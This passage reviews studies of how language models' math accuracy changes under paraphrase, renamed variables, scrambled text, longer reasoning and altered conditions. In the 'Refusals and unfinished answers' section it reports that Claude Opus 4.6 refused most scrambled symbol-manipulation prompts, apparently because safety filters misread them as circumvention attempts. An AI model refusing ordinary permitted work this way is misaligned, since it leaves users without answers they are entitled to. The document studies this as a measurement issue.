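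A small net change in accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Llama-3 8B solved 77.8% of the original GSM8K problems. When Faghih and colleagues compared its original answers with the most common answer across each problem's wordings, 10.9% of the right answers had become wrong and 23.3% of the wrong ones had become right. Across all problems, accuracy lost 8.5 points (0.778 × 10.9) and gained 5.2 (0.222 × 23.3), for a net fall of 3.3 points. Counting only the losses, as Han and colleagues did, would make the effect more than twice as large.

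The two experiments' results are also hard to reconcile. Llama-3-8B's flip rate of 43.8% means it solved at most 56.2% of the problems after Han and colleagues changed only the number format. Yet it averaged 71.4% when Faghih and colleagues reworded whole questions. Writing "5 dollars" for "$5" should not be more disruptive than rewording the whole question. The difference may come from the prompts or the scoring. Han and colleagues required the answer to follow a special marker, and a model that omits the marker can lose a point for a correct solution.

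Experts can reduce the risk of changing a problem's meaning by writing the equivalent versions themselves. *MathAdv* (2026) takes this approach with theorem-proving problems, in English and in Lean. Most models solved more problems only in the original version than only in the rewritten one. DeepSeek-R1 solved several only in the original version and none only in the rewritten one. The counts are small, but their direction is the same across model families.

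### Renamed variables

The variable names in an algebra problem are arbitrary, as long as each name always refers to the same quantity. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this with the Putnam, a difficult competition for university students in North America. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, contains all 1,051 problems from 1938 to 2024. They renamed the variables of each problem in four ways, using helpful names ("radius" for the radius of a cone), unrelated words ("monument"), misleading terms ("perimeterlength" for a radius) and random letters ("qzxwvtnp").

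They also made a fifth version that goes beyond a surface edit. This rewrite changes the mathematical setting and the answer but keeps the overall plan of the solution. In one problem about the best shape for a buoy, for example, two cones become one. The solver still has to express the surface and volume, eliminate a variable and find the maximum, but ends up with a different equation. These are the scores of three of the 18 models, in percent:

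| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.4 | 51.5 | 26.5 |
| Helpful names | 75.2 | 52.8 | 23.0 |
| Unrelated words | 74.3 | 47.6 | 22.2 |
| Misleading terms | 72.8 | 49.5 | 21.7 |
| Random letters | 72.9 | 46.8 | 21.4 |
| New setting, same plan | 63.5 | 38.6 | 13.8 |

Renaming lowered most models' scores by a few points at most. But after a renaming, models failed an average of 33.8% of the problems they had solved in their original form. As with paraphrases, newly solved problems offset most of these losses. Out of every 100 problems, the 18 models on average failed about 10 that they had solved before and solved about 7 that they had failed, so the average score fell from about 28% on the originals to 25% with random letters.

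Many of these changes may have nothing to do with the names, since each model attempted each problem only once and a second attempt at the same text can turn out differently. When Hao and colleagues retested four models on the renamed problems they had failed, the models solved 23% to 27% of them without help. Given the opening of an expert's proof to continue from, they solved 35% to 44%. So chance explains some of the losses, while others seem to reflect a failure to find the right approach.

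The rewrites with a new setting lowered scores by about 10 points on average. Hao and colleagues infer that the models' main remaining weakness is carrying a plan over to a changed problem. Their own check on difficulty weakens this claim. A language model that compared each rewrite with its original, without seeing any test results, rated 487 of the 1,051 rewrites harder and only 27 easier. On the 537 pairs it rated equally difficult, the average drop was 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the most harmful kind of renaming. Much of the original effect therefore seems to come from harder problems, though a difference remains.

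Renaming still affects at least one newer model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on a sample of 100 problems fell from 58.8% to 47.1% with random letters and from 56.6% to 32.9% on the rewrites. The starting scores differ because each comparison includes only problems for which both versions received a valid answer and grade.

### Scrambled layout

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of problems, mostly by scrambling it, but keeps their numbers, logic and answers. It applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong US high school students. A short program can reverse each transformation exactly.

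| Group | Transformations | What the solver has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Added pairs of "not"; words swapped for opposites; terms in wrappers, such as 3(p) for p | Cancel the additions or look up the replacements |
| Interleaving | Two problems mixed line by line, word by word or character by character | Separate them and keep the first |
| Reversal | Sentences in reverse order; words in reverse order; the letters of each word in reverse order | Restore the order |
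| Grids | Text along a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth across rows or columns | Follow the path and copy out the characters |

Reversing the word order turns "Mira buys 3 boxes of 8 pencils" into "pencils 8 of boxes 3 buys Mira". Reversing the letters within each word instead gives "ariM syub 3 sexob fo 8 slicnep". This second method would also turn 24 into 42, so a solver that didn't reverse the digits back would solve a different problem.

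Each prompt described the transformation in plain English and told the model to restore the text before solving the problem, except for the added pairs of "not", which need no explanation. Golikov and colleagues collected 8 answers per problem from each of three commercial models and 16 from each of five open ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open models, it fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but for a different reason.

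All the models handled substitutions fairly well. The open models had far more trouble with reversals and grids, and Qwen3-30B solved no problems when the transformation mixed two problems character by character or wrote the text in a zigzag. Tokenization is a likely cause. A model normally receives "boxes" as one token, but it receives scattered letters as many smaller tokens, which it has to reassemble before it can interpret the word.

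### Refusals and unfinished answers

Claude's 52% drop is close to those of the weakest open models, but Golikov and colleagues attribute it to refusals rather than bad mathematics. Claude refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions.

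A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the score is the share of prompts a model answers multiplied by its accuracy on those prompts. Suppose a model solves 95% of normal problems. On scrambled ones, it answers half and gets 90% of those right. Its score is 0.5 × 90% = 45%, an apparent drop of 50 points. Another model that answers every scrambled problem and gets 45% right has the same score, but its failures are all wrong answers, while the first model's are mostly refusals.

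Leaving out the refusals would give the first model 90%, but this could be too generous, because a model may refuse the prompts it would have found hardest. Claude's refusals were concentrated among the symbol-level tasks that many open models failed. If the first model had answered the half it refused, its overall accuracy could have been anywhere from 45%, with all of those answers wrong, to 95%, with all of them right. The 45% figure is the relevant one for someone who needs an answer, but anyone making a claim about reasoning has to report the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered prompts separately.

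Unfinished answers raise a similar problem. Golikov and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer and counted any answer that reached this limit as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle task and solved none of the problems, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit. A higher limit would show whether the model was making progress or repeating itself. Qwen3-30B averaged 13,000 tokens on the task with text running up and down columns, so at most about 40% of its answers can have reached the limit. Only 1% were correct, so most of its failures must have another cause.

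Models can also give up on problems with milder edits. In PutnamGAP, Claude Opus 4 failed some problems it had originally solved after their variables were given misleading names. In 63% of these failures, its answer was very short or less than a quarter as long as its original solution. When the new names were unrelated words, the figure was 1%. Yet its overall score fell by 4.8 points with misleading names and 4.3 with unrelated words, so judging by accuracy alone, the two kinds of names would seem to cause the same difficulty.

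### Whether unscrambling text is mathematical reasoning

Golikov and colleagues argue that their transformations leave the mathematics unchanged and that a person with pen and paper can undo them, so a robust reasoner should be able to as well. This argument has some merit, because restoring a text means applying a stated rule many times in the right order and keeping track of the results, which is close to what a general procedure requires. A model that can solve competition problems but can't follow such a rule has a real limitation.

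But it is a poor measure of mathematical reasoning in particular. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across rows and 65% when it ran up and down columns. The mathematics was identical, so the 34-point difference must come from reading the grid or the effort of reading it. A mathematician who lost their place in a grid of letters wouldn't seem worse at mathematics. A surface edit is also supposed to keep the required steps the same, but this one adds dozens or hundreds of steps before the first calculation.

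These extra steps may also interfere with the ones that follow. Golikov and colleagues tested this by giving models several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems increased. A model may therefore restore a scrambled problem perfectly and still do worse on it, because it has already written thousands of tokens. The experiment supports their view that handling long outputs is a separate weakness, but it doesn't measure how many scrambled problems the models failed to restore.

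Scoring unscrambling and solving separately would show how much each contributes to a model's errors. A researcher could ask a model only to restore the scrambled text, compare the result with the original character by character, and then give the model the restored problem in a new conversation. If a model restored 70% of the problems correctly and then solved 95% of those, its combined score would be about 67%, and nearly all of the loss would come from the unscrambling.

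## Making the reasoning longer or more complex

Making a problem's reasoning longer almost always lowers accuracy, partly because longer calculations allow more mistakes. Before researchers can treat the drop as a sign of pattern matching, they need to estimate how much accuracy a solver using a sound procedure would also lose.

### Depth, width and numerical size

A reasoning graph can grow in different directions. Its depth is the number of nodes on the longest path from a starting value to the answer. Its width is the amount of work on shorter side paths, whose results the solver has to keep until the main path needs them. The graph can also keep its shape while the numbers in it get larger. DARG, which extracts graphs from GSM8K problems, raises one of these at a time:

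| Control | What DARG changes | Mira's problem afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (+1 to +4) | Splits the value at the start of the longest path | 3 boxes, each with 6 black and 3 red pencils; 5 given away: 3 × (6 + 3) − 5 = 22 |
| Width (+1 to +4) | Splits the value at the start of a shorter path | 3 boxes of 8; 2 pencils for a brother and 4 for a sister: 3 × 8 − (2 + 4) = 18 |
| Numerical size (+2 to +8) | Draws new values that need longer arithmetic | 37 boxes of 89; 58 given away: 37 × 89 − 58 = 3,235 |

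The depth and width edits in the table each add one operation, so they differ only in where the operation goes. DARG can't widen a problem that has no shorter path to split.

### What DyVal and DARG found

The DyVal and DARG results date from 2023 and 2024, and all the models they tested are now old. Zhu and colleagues tested DyVal's seven tasks at four levels of complexity. In arithmetic, a full tree has 1 operation at the easiest level and 7 at the hardest, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 23% between the two. GPT-4 did best overall, and its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo grew with complexity. When they varied each complexity control separately for GPT-3.5-Turbo, increasing depth lowered accuracy the most.

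They also gave the hardest mathematics and logic problems to 82 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Both GPT models beat the human average on most tasks, so a low score on these problems doesn't distinguish models from people who can reason.

Four other models, including WizardMath-13B, scored zero on every task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these models' good results on older benchmarks may reflect contamination or poor training data. But some tasks have only two possible answers, true and false, so random guessing would get about half the questions right. A score of zero suggests the models failed to give answers in the required format, between triple angle brackets.

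Zhang, Chen and Yang tested 15 models with DARG. These are the scores of five of them, in percent, on the original GSM8K problems and at the highest level of each control:

| Model | Original | Numerical size +8 | Width +4 | Depth +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.0 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 42.0 | 67.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.8 | 39.2 | 67.1 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.2 | 21.4 | 62.5 | 45.5 |
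| Llama-3-8B | 78.8 | 12.8 | 46.0 | 26.5 |

Claude 3 Opus lost 51.5 percentage points, or 54% of its original score, when depth rose by 4. The models' ranking depends on which property of the problem is changed. Claude 3 Opus led Llama-3-70B by 46 points on large numbers, but the two were about level on depth. The depth scores all end in .0 or .5, which suggests that each level had 200 problems rather than the 500 that Zhang, Chen and Yang describe. With 200 problems, a score of 43.5% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the top four models are indistinguishable on depth.

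In samples of GPT-4 Turbo's failures, larger numbers led to more arithmetic errors in otherwise correct solutions, while greater depth and width led to more reasoning errors.

To summarise a decline in one number, Zhang, Chen and Yang average the share of accuracy that a model keeps from each level to the next. As numerical size rose, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.0, 88.6, 88.0, 78.4 and 67.8. The shares are:

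- 88.6 ÷ 95.0 = 93.3%
- 88.0 ÷ 88.6 = 99.3%
- 78.4 ÷ 88.0 = 89.1%
- 67.8 ÷ 78.4 = 86.5%

Their average is 92.0%. This retention measure is convenient for comparing models, but it hides that Claude lost almost nothing at the second increase and 13.5% at the fourth. It also becomes misleading when accuracy is near zero. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 21.8% at the first increase, a retention of only 44%, and from 7.6% to 5.4% at the last, a retention of 71%. Retention was higher at the last increase because the model had little accuracy left to lose, not because it had become more robust.

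### How much accuracy a sound procedure would lose

Suppose a solver has the right procedure and carries out each step correctly with probability p. If errors are independent and any error makes the answer wrong, its accuracy on a problem with n steps is p^n. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states this result formally. A solver that gets 95% of four-step problems right has p = 0.95^(1/4), or about 98.7% per step. It should score about 90% on problems with eight steps (0.987^8), 81% with 16 and 66% with 32.

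Claude 3 Opus scored far below this line. Raising the depth by 4 adds four operations to each problem. If the original problems had four steps, a reasonable figure for GSM8K, the predicted score is 90%, but the model scored 43.5%. The prediction would still be about 86% if every original problem had only two steps, the minimum in GSM8K.

Faulty problems can't explain most of the difference. Zhang, Chen and Yang inspected a sample of the new problems that GPT-4 Turbo had failed and found that 92.5% matched their graphs. If the other 7.5% had wrong answer keys, and such problems were equally common throughout the test, a score of 90% would fall to about 83%. The rewritten text and the loss of any memorized answers could also lower scores, but they also affect the numerical variants, where Claude lost only 6.4 points at the smallest increase in numerical size. Some of the longer problems may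 still have been ambiguous in ways that a comparison with the graph would miss. If not, the model's procedure probably worked less well on deeper problems.

This conclusion depends on the assumptions behind the line, which are only approximately true:

- **Equal steps.** The added steps must be about as hard as the original ones, with numbers of similar size.
- **A constant error rate.** *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same formula but found that models' step accuracy changes over a long task.
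- **No corrections.** A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the line.
- **The right unit.** *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, so treating every token as an equally risky step exaggerates the decline.

Longer tasks can also be harder from the start. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. A rising error rate explains such shortfalls better than the paper's explanation, which is that errors come in runs because an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. DeepSeek V3's rate of early failures, for example, rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on the longest. Runs of errors can't explain the shortfall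 alone because, for a given average error rate, they leave more attempts free of error than scattered errors do.

The line itself may have the wrong shape. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied repetitive tasks such as long arithmetic and reversing lists, and found that the simple formula fits the data poorly. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts, add up over a text until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, r for the error rate and q for the number of plausible directions an error can take. If q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is

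1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

If r is set so that accuracy is 95% at length 4, Raju and Netrapalli's formula gives 53% at length 8 and 17% at length 16, compared with 90% and 81% from the simple formula. They did not design their formula for word problems, so it doesn't predict Claude's score. But it shows that accumulated errors can make accuracy fall steeply even when the procedure doesn't change.

A score on the line is also ambiguous. Ordinary slips could explain it, but so could a model chaining together familiar templates, each reliable on its own.

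The kinds of errors a model makes can be more informative than how far its accuracy falls. DARG also lengthened the task in which a model decides whether walking directions lead back to the start. When Zhang, Chen and Yang added 16 movements, accuracy on problems with the answer "yes" fell by more than 40% for every model except GPT-4 Turbo, while accuracy on "no" problems stayed fairly stable. They suggest that this might be confirmation bias. A simpler explanation is that errors accumulate. A model that loses track of its position will usually calculate an endpoint away from the start and answer "no", which is wrong on the "yes" problems but right on the "no" problems.

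### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute over longer problems began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They distrusted the usual benchmarks, partly because models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one while people did better, a possible sign of contamination. They used four puzzles of adjustable size instead:

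| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a row with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present | 11 for N = 3; no single formula |
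| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to N |

The researchers collected 25 answers per model for each size of puzzle and checked every move with a simulator. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both types fell to nearly zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near the point of collapse, reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

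Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities. They gave several reasons for thinking that length alone didn't explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Its first mistake in a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, typically came around move 100. Models also did no better when the prompt included a solution algorithm that they only had to carry out.

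This last result is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. For Checker Jumping, the prompt contained a search procedure that tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, and writing out the search could take many more steps than the solution. The experiment therefore shows little about whether models can carry out prescribed steps in Checker Jumping.

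### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. One objection was that long solutions don't fit within the output limit of 64,000 tokens. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000. Puzzles with more than 12 disks were therefore unfair, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves them out.

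But an 8-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the token limit can't explain the collapse. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that models choose to stop early, citing an answer in which a model broke off its list of moves to keep it short. Such answers would count as failures, but the moves they do list should be correct. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, and in 8-disk puzzles the first came around move 40 of 255.

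Lawsen's objection invalidates the River Crossing results for six or more pairs, because those puzzles have no solution with the three-person boat used in the experiment. The original experiment counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these puzzles, but they attribute the change to a shift in the puzzle's dynamics at that size and don't say that the puzzles were unsolvable. The objection doesn't explain the failures with three pairs, because that puzzle is solvable.

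Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could work it out themselves, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and solutions to it are probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out in their reply to critics. The programs also don't show that the models could carry out the algorithm move by move. The two sides were partly arguing about whether knowing a procedure or executing it reliably should be called reasoning.

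Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the puzzle rather than the length of the output. But dividing the task into short requests doesn't reduce the total number of moves, and a single illegal move still ruins the attempt. The experiment is therefore evidence against output limits as the cause, but accumulated errors could still explain the failures.

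In River Crossing, the results were reversed. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, and struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easier because one pair can stay with the boat and take the others across one pair at a time, so that no actor is ever without their agent. This takes 197 crossings, 99 over and 98 back, all following the same pattern. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles, or even across versions of one puzzle.

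### Whether a collapse needs a special explanation

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. This table shows how often a solver with a fixed accuracy per move would complete the whole puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
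| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right has a 77% chance of finishing an 8-disk puzzle without a mistake, but only a 2% chance with 12 disks, although it follows the same procedure throughout. Plotted against the number of disks, this drop looks like a collapse. Occasional slips are also consistent with an early first mistake. At 99% accuracy per move, a solver makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, which is roughly where Claude made its first mistake in the ten-disk puzzle.

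Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random sampling as a source of errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next token. The model collapsed at 8 disks, although it had solved 18.2% of puzzles of that size with normal sampling. Random sampling therefore didn't cause the collapse, but accumulated errors still could have, because a model's most likely token can also be wrong.

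Still, a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. If Claude's near-perfect score on five disks means 95%, it should have solved about 66% of the eight-disk puzzles, but almost none of the solutions in its working at that size were correct. It also failed before move 50 in some 12-disk puzzles, though it got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks. Its error rate must have been higher in larger puzzles, even in the opening moves. A change of method could explain this. Lawsen notes that in large puzzles models tend to skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list of moves, which makes it easier to lose track of the disks. In that case, the model has a procedure that works on small puzzles but doesn't keep using it on large ones, which is a weakness in reasoning, but a narrower one than having no procedure.

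### Newer models on the same puzzles

Newer models still fail when the puzzles become large enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. The models did well at low complexity, but they often lost more than half of their accuracy beyond a threshold that varied by puzzle, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

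Utsho and colleagues expected real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to collapse abruptly, so they read the sharp falls as evidence of pattern matching. But their paper also includes the formula for accumulated error in the Tower of Hanoi, which predicts a sharp fall for any solver with a fixed error rate. The broken rules and lost positions they report are also ambiguous, since a single slip can cause both. Their finding that gains on one type of puzzle did not carry over to others is better evidence of narrow methods.

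By the same arithmetic, progress can look small on these charts. A solver with 99% accuracy per move has an even chance of completing about 69 moves without an error, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing about 693. But ten times as many moves corresponds to only about three more disks, so a much more reliable model will still seem to collapse only slightly further to the right on the chart.

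Very long solutions are possible when a system doesn't depend on a single unchecked run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies language models to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have a 50% chance of finishing in one run without corrections, a model could average no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves.

Researchers can also measure the accuracy of single steps instead of inferring it from short puzzles. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping and, in one condition, shows the model only the current position and asks for one move and the resulting position. Researchers can then count wrong moves separately from mistakes in updating the position. If a model makes 99.9% of these isolated moves correctly but completes far fewer eight-disk puzzles in one run than the 77% expected from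 that accuracy, the extra failures must come from working through a long sequence.

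## Changing the conditions of a problem so that a learned solution no longer fits

Lengthening a problem leaves the old method valid, so a model can fail just because it makes more mistakes. Changing a condition tests for template matching more directly, because a model that matches templates should give a particular wrong answer. When Mira gives away a box, for example, it should answer 23 instead of 16.

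However, condition edits have their own typical flaws. A problem edited to require different steps may also be harder than the original, and a fact added as a distraction may not be clearly irrelevant.

### Small changes that require a new method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters 279 problems from level 5, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Twelve PhD students wrote two versions of each problem, a simple alteration that the original method still solves and a hard one that it doesn't. They changed as little text as possible and gave both versions new answers, so a memorized answer would be wrong. The models were not allowed to run code, because a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possibility.

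In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible trios, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the solver must find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker therefore has to be in the middle, which leaves 20 of 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in 10 of 20 attempts. In about 3 of the 10 failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

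These are the scores of five of the 18 models, in percent:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise drops of 16.5 percentage points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini between the simple versions and the hard ones. Measured from the original problems, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

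The simple versions are a better baseline than the originals because, like the hard versions, they are new to the models, have new answers and come from the same writers. Of the original problems, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. On the training problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.1% on the originals and 35.4% on the simple versions. On the test problems, its score rose from 24.4% to 26.1%. The model had probably memorized some of the training problems, so comparing the originals with the hard versions would mix the effect of memorization with any failure to change method.

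### Whether the hard versions are just harder

The simple versions don't control for the added difficulty of the hard versions. Huang and colleagues told the problem writers that hard versions should require deeper understanding and harder skills. Common changes included raising the degree of a polynomial, choosing numbers too large for trial and error, and removing a symmetry that had simplified the problem. Even a solver with a general procedure would lose accuracy on such problems. No people took the test, so nobody knows how much accuracy a good mathematician would lose.

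The models' errors are better evidence that they apply remembered methods without checking them than the drop in accuracy is. After reading 20 error cases, Huang and colleagues estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from applying a remembered method or assumption without checking it. For 56 problems, o1-mini solved at least one of the easier versions but not the hard one. If 40% of those failures had this cause, they would account for about 22 problems, or 8 percentage points, which is roughly half of the drop. But if the 40% means 8 of 20 cases, the true share could be from about 20% to 60%.

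Classifying the errors also requires judgement. In another pair, the original problem is to find all whole numbers that satisfy an equation, while the hard version is to find only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both as its answer. Huang and colleagues attribute this to memory of the original. But the model had solved the harder equation, and it could have lost track of the word "smallest" during a long calculation without remembering the original problem.

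Comparing wrong answers with the original answer key avoids this judgement. On the hard versions, 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem, compared with none of 14 on the simple versions. Its solutions were worded differently, so it was not reciting. Ignoring the changed condition and solving the original problem would produce these matches, but it can explain only a minority of the errors.

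Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem with its solution before each altered one. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58.4% to 83.2% on the simple versions and from 38.7% to 49.5% on the hard ones. For o1-mini, 24 answers on the hard versions changed from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, which the researchers interpreted as help and misdirection cancelling out. However, o1-mini's answers vary between attempts, so some of these 48 would probably have changed anyway. It scored higher with the original problem as the example (78.5%) than with a random problem on the same subject (76.0%), so the old solution evidently helped it more than it misled it.

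More recent evidence suggests that models do adjust their approach. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) compared how often models used different problem-solving techniques in their solutions to the 115 problem sets in the test part. Its measure of difference is 0 when two solutions use the same mix of techniques. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the measure averaged 0.043 between original and simple versions and 0.066 between original and hard ones, and this gap was already present in the opening steps. The model therefore probably does not always repeat the old method. But it may still do so on individual problems, which an average can hide, and when it does change technique, it may choose the wrong one. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the simple versions and 84% of the hard ones.

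Researchers could separate difficulty from misdirection by rewriting each hard version so that it no longer resembles the original problem, without changing the hard version's mathematics. If models solved the rewritten problems more often, the resemblance must have misled them. If they did equally badly, they probably failed the hard versions because the mathematics was difficult.

Condition edits can also be automated. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of a problem's numbers, supplies the original answer, and has a model rewrite the problem so that the hidden number becomes the answer. Mira would buy 3 boxes of pencils, give away 5 pencils and have 19 left, and the solver would have to find how many each box held, which is (19 + 5) ÷ 3 = 8. The answer key needs no calculation because the 8 comes from the original problem, but a model that remembers the original text has already seen that number.

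### Changes that make the solver revise the problem

RE-IMAGINE, by Xu and colleagues, organises its edits into three levels. The inspiration is the ladder of causation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from noticing associations, through predicting the effect of an action, to working out what would have happened if something had been different. The first level, "observe", consists of the original benchmark problems. The second, "mutate", changes or adds details but keeps the logic. The third, "imagine", adds a statement that revises something the problem has already said. The six edits would affect Mira's problem as follows:

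| Level and edit | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutate: SampleValues | 4 boxes of 7 pencils, 6 given away | 22 |
| Mutate: UselessInfo | Mira's brother has twice as many pencils as she gives away | 19 |
| Imagine: AddDependence | Suppose Mira finds 4 pencils in addition to those she buys | 23 |
| Imagine: InsertConditional | Suppose Mira gives pencils away only if she buys more than 30, and otherwise gives away none | 24 |
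| Imagine: CounterFactual | Assume each box holds 9 pencils instead of 8 | 22 |
| Imagine: Bi-CounterFactual | Does Mira have at least 10 pencils left? Would she if she had bought only 1 box? | Yes; no |

Xu and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families, the newest from 2024. Most scored about 95% on the original GSM8K problems. Changing the values lowered accuracy by around 10% for nearly all the models, while adding useless information lowered it less, especially for larger models. The "imagine" edits lowered it the most. At most about 7% of the items the researchers reviewed by hand were invalid, too few to explain this.

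Extra steps don't explain the lower accuracy either. Average accuracy across all the models was lower on "imagine" problems with three steps than on original problems with seven. This comparison is a useful control that MATH-Perturb lacks, but it counts only arithmetic operations. A solver also has to notice that a later sentence overrides an earlier one, decide which quantity it changes and discard the old value.

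Some of the "imagine" edits also leave the old method correct. With 9 pencils per box instead of 8, the solver still multiplies and subtracts. A model that answers 19 has made an error by ignoring the correction, but the problem didn't require a new method. The inserted condition is a better test of template matching because it removes the subtraction.

The wording of the prompt may also have affected the results. It warned models that the question might be a trick meant to confuse them with additional information, and told them to look for irrelevant details, new assumptions and distractors. This warning would help on problems with useless information added, but it could hurt on the "imagine" problems, where a model might dismiss the added sentence as the trick. Xu and colleagues did not report a comparison without the warning.

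Their experiments with code avoid some of these problems. They used CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions whose output a model must predict. The researchers altered the functions, for example by swapping the branches of an if-else statement. They either changed the code directly or left it unchanged and described the change afterwards. Accuracy fell in both cases, but it fell further when models had to apply the change themselves, so having to revise a text adds difficulty even when the type of alteration is the same.

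### Tests that change the rules

A test can change a rule that all problems of a type share, rather than changing a single problem. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does this with 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and music. In base 9, for example, the digits stop at 8 and a carry is worth nine. To add 27 and 35, the solver adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, writes 3, carries 1 and reaches 63 instead of 62. Adapting to base 9 requires understanding how carrying works, so having memorized base-10 sums is not enough.

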